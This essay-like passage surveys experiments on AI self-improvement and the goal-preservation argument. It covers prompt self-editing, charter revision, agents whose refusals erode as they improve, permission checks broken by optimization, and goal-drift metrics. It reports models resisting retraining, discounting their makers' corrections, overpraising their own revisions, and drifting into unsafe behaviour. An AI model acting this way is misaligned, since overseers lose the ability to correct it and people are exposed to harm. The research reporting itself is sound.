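|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Overall, the new prompt won 18 of the 76 comparisons and the old one won 16. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompts, which were compared with an empty one. Their later changes were as likely to make things worse as better.

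In one run, GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt for 101 rounds, and typically about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. It described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". The judge could not reliably tell any of the sampled revisions from what came before. GPT-5.1 made its prompts longer and more elaborate, but when its earlier versions clearly preferred one answer, they more often chose their own, which was more concise.

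This test fits the goal-preservation argument rather well, because the earlier version of the model judges the changes by its own standards. An agent with good foresight would adopt only changes that its earlier self would approve of. Even if it wants to keep its goals, it can't do so reliably unless it can tell a better version of itself from a worse one. GPT-5.1 often adopted changes that its earlier self liked less, without noticing. No model seems to have considered that a draft might have done well in a test conversation by chance. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found no mention of this possibility.

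Since each model judged its own answers, the test shows only whether the model could detect a difference. An outside judge might have found improvements that the models missed.

### Why keeping the words is weak evidence

A *stated value* is one that a system claims to hold, while an *acted value* is one that shows in what it does. Suppose an AI traffic controller writes its own instructions. The first version mentions pedestrian safety, and the controller gives pedestrians 20 seconds to cross a wide road. By the hundredth version, the instructions mention "unbounded pedestrian safety" three times, but the controller has cut the crossing time to 8 seconds to keep the cars moving. Anyone who judged the controller by counting those words would wrongly conclude that it had come to care more about pedestrians.

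A model can also keep a behavior after the words describing it are removed from its prompt. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but in Sonnet's own tests it worked as well as an earlier 50-word version. Sonnet presumably stayed helpful because it was trained to be.

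The models could edit only their prompts, not the parameters set by training. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any self-editing. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The prompts therefore seem to have mostly restated values the models had already learned in training, and a model that dropped honesty from its prompt might have remained about as honest as before. The models' stated values survived the editing, but the experiment posed little risk to the values they acted on.

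A few of the models' own tests came closer to measuring the values a model acts on. GPT-5.1 checked one new version of itself by asking it how to make weapons. The new version refused, and the requests triggered a content policy warning from OpenAI. This was only one kind of test, but it is better evidence of the new version's values than a prompt that mentions safety.

### Models that edit their guiding principles

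In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, describes an experiment in which he let AI models revise the documents that define their guiding principles. These documents are similar to the constitutions discussed earlier. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more carefully from harm.

Every model also gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to that of the company that created it. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which a mature Friendly AI would give its programmers no special standing. It has the same drawback, since a model that gives less weight to its makers' interests might also give less weight to their corrections.

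Naam called the experiment "surprisingly positive" but added warnings about Anthropic and about people losing control of AI.

The results are roughly what one would expect if the models judged the changes by their present goals. Developers train models to be honest and avoid harm, and the models wrote themselves more rules of that kind. A more mundane explanation is that almost any well-trained model, like almost any person, would add such rules to an ethical charter if asked to improve it, whether or not it would follow them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test the models under their new rules in situations where honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

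Using a different model as the tester would help. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam said he would like people to use their AIs to check one another's. A model from another company might notice faults that a model misses in its own successor, though models with similar training could miss the same faults.

Other research has found that some trained models act to keep their current values when told that retraining will change those values. This behavior is closer to Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill than anything in the self-editing experiments.

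### Agents that improve at their tasks and stop refusing

An AI can become less safe even if nobody, including the AI, is trying to change its values. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve themselves by changing their model's parameters, their memory, their tools or their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). It calls unintended harmful changes *misevolution*.

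In one experiment, a coding agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that seemed useful. Its language model, Qwen3-Coder, did not change. Before the experiment, the agent refused 99.4% of a set of requests for harmful code. When given the strategies, it refused only 54.4%.

In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging a workflow to get better results on programming problems. The best arrangement generated three answers and then combined them, but the combining step could favor a more detailed answer over a safer one. When the request was for malicious software, it selected code that actually contacted an attacker's server over code that only simulated the contact by printing a message.

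Shao and colleagues then tried simple repairs. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and added a safety reminder to the step that combined the answers. The table shows how often each system refused harmful requests.

| What the system changed | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over 3 rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

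Training can have a similar effect. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems for itself and learns by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after this self-training, even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. They tracked two of the models over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. Some extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

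Memory can cause a more sudden failure. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. If its designers had stopped testing at round 50, they would have thought it was stable.

Agents that wrote their own tools often reused them carelessly. In tests with eight leading models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used it without a necessary check.

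The systems became less safe in all of these experiments, and for much the same reason. They kept whatever changes helped them with their tasks, and refusing a harmful request did not count as success. The agents didn't foresee the side effects, and none knowingly chose a reckless future self over a cautious one. In most cases, a procedure that people had designed decided which changes to keep. The results therefore don't refute the goal-preservation argument, but they show that an AI can improve itself without meeting the argument's conditions.

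### When a safe version exists but does not run

Recovering lost safety can depend partly on choosing the right version of a program. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have to check permissions before acting. A language model, called the editor, repeatedly rewrote each program, usually to make it cheaper to run. The editor never changed.

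For example, suppose an office program checks an assistant's permission every time the assistant opens a confidential file. A faster version stores the result and checks again only when the assistant's own pass changes. This works until the office lets managers lend their access to assistants. If a manager then loses access, any assistant who borrowed it should lose it too. But the assistant's pass hasn't changed, so the faster program keeps opening the files.

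Zhang and colleagues had three AI models optimize programs over four rounds, running full tests in each round, and then introduced a new rule of this kind. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 now allowed forbidden actions, while the original, slower programs were all still correct. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. A cleverer shortcut may depend on more assumptions, and the earlier tests could not reveal those assumptions because they were still true at the time.

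The outcome then depended on which programs had to pass the updated tests. The table shows the state of all 72 programs six rounds after the new rule.

| What had to pass the updated tests | Unsafe | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since old scores still counted | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program that the editor revises | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program that runs | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

Checking the program that the editor revises did not improve safety if the choice of which program to run could still depend on an old score. Even the updated tests were incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues combined events in new ways, they found two unsafe programs among the 72 in the third row.

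The same problem appeared in 48 longer runs that used parts of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of these runs, an unsafe program remained the top choice until round 100 because of its old score, although the archive always contained a correct one. Recalculating the scores under the new rule led the selection procedure to choose a correct program in every run.

A program that has become unsafe can also stay unsafe when the rules don't change. If the current program and both of the editor's new proposals have failed the tests, rejecting the proposals and keeping the current program leaves a program running that is known to be unsafe. This situation arose 14 times in one comparison. Returning to the original program restored safety every time, while keeping the current one never did. The original is a good fallback only if it passes the current tests. If no version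 passes, the system should pause.

The original was also often a better starting point for repairs. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and gave the editors six rounds to fix them. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the editors worked on the failed code, compared with one when they worked on the original. The size of the difference depended on the editor. This somewhat supports the idea that a mind changing in small steps should keep going back to its original version, as Ruth the nurse could have done while reducing her distress.

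Even with these precautions, two methods in a study of 288 groups of matched runs ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. One method tested every program in full from the start, and the other went back, when necessary, to an earlier program that passed the current tests.

The goal-preservation argument works only if the system that recognizes the better option also gets to choose it. In these experiments, an editor could write a safe program, but a separate ranking rule could leave it unused. A model that helps a company build its successor is in a similar position, because the company makes the choice.

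### A measure of "goal drift" that mostly measures text

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) presents safeguards meant to stop self-improvement before it goes wrong in a model that repeatedly revises its work. The researchers tested them on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering, with up to 20 rounds per task. In each round, a program scored the model's answer and put the results into a prompt for the next attempt.

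The program stopped the process if the answers had stopped improving, if they broke critical rules, if earlier gains seemed likely to disappear, or if a *Goal Drift Index* rose too high. This index compares a new answer with the original one in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

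Suppose a model first gives a wrong answer to a math problem and then a correct one with much more explanation. If the four changes are 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the index is 0.114 + 0.116 + 0.168 + 0.06 = 0.458, which is above the limit of 0.44. The program would stop the model for "goal drift", even though it had only corrected a mistake. If the model had invented a source but kept the same style and most of the same words, the index might have stayed low.

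The results suggest that this second problem is real. On the truthfulness tasks, the average index was 0.354, well below the limit, but Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications. The models broke no rules in programming and mathematics, but those rules were mostly narrow, easily checked requirements, such as writing valid code. The models stayed safe in that limited sense while their scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, compared with only 3.8% in truthfulness.

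Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed. They assumed that unprotected systems would probably drift more. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 rounds, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The index measures changes in answers, not goals, and the program controlled when to stop, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would protect its own goals.

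### What happens to values that an agent may edit

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) began with an agent that could not change its values. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, spent 15 rounds improving a program for a task such as packing circles into a square or playing a form of Tetris. The agent's instructions included a short statement of values, which the experimenters' software restored at the start of every round.

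The statements came from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. One favored openness to change and included the instruction "prefer the bold transformation", while another favored the opposite, conservation. A third favored self-enhancement and a fourth favored concern for others. For comparison, some agents received no statement of values and others received an irrelevant text of similar length. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks.

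The values clearly affected both the agents' scores and the kind of programs they produced. Over all six tasks, a randomly chosen agent with the openness values outscored one with no values about 69% of the time, while an agent with the conservation values did so a little over a third of the time. On one contest problem, all the openness agents switched to new search methods, while all the conservation agents kept a method that divided the area into columns.

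A stated value can affect what an agent does, even when the underlying model stays the same. The effect becomes part of the code, so later rounds build on earlier choices. Liang and colleagues measured performance, not safety, and warned that a higher score does not make a set of values ethically better.

They then let agents edit their values on the contest problem. The differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their former size. The openness agents did worse than with fixed values, and the conservation agents did better. Most of the edited statements grew to several times their original length and turned into detailed advice about the task.

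If these values had been final goals, the goal-preservation argument predicts that the agents would have protected them. An agent that wanted to be bold for its own sake would be unlikely to replace boldness with tips about polygons. The agents seem to have treated their values more like subgoals, which they could revise to get a better score. That would be consistent with the argument, since subgoals are supposed to change when something else would work better. But the openness agents made themselves worse at the task, so they were poor at foreseeing which changes would help.

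### From these experiments to a seed AI

A seed AI might change itself thousands of times, while most of these systems stopped within 20 rounds. The models in Stroganov's experiment adopted 690 new prompts. Suppose thorough tests had found that none of these prompts damaged the model's values. If each change carried the same independent risk, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 0.4% per change. At 0.4%, a mind's goals would have less than a 2% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. The risk may not be constant either, since the customer-service agent collapsed only after about 50 rounds.

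In most of the experiments the underlying model also stayed the same, so it did not get better at improving itself. Its training may have kept its values stable however much it rewrote its prompt or code. A seed AI could alter whatever keeps its values stable. The self-training experiments by Shao and colleagues come closest to this kind of change, because the model's parameters changed, and safety declined in every case. But the models were fairly small, and people had designed the training method. A more capable AI might foresee the damage and prevent it, or it might find shortcuts whose hidden assumptions are harder to detect, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

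Researchers also have to infer goals from behavior. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost a goal, or it may still have the goal but fail to recognize the harm. Even when behavior stays the same, an agent that cares about people can look the same in tests as one that behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching.

A more direct experiment would offer a model something like Gandhi's pill. Researchers could train a model to have an unusual, easily measured goal, such as saving electricity even when this slows its work, and then let it choose between a successor that keeps the goal and a more capable one that wastes power. If the model correctly predicted how both would behave and still chose the wasteful one, that would count against the goal-preservation argument. If it could not predict their behavior, its choice would reveal little about whether it wanted to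 keep its goal.
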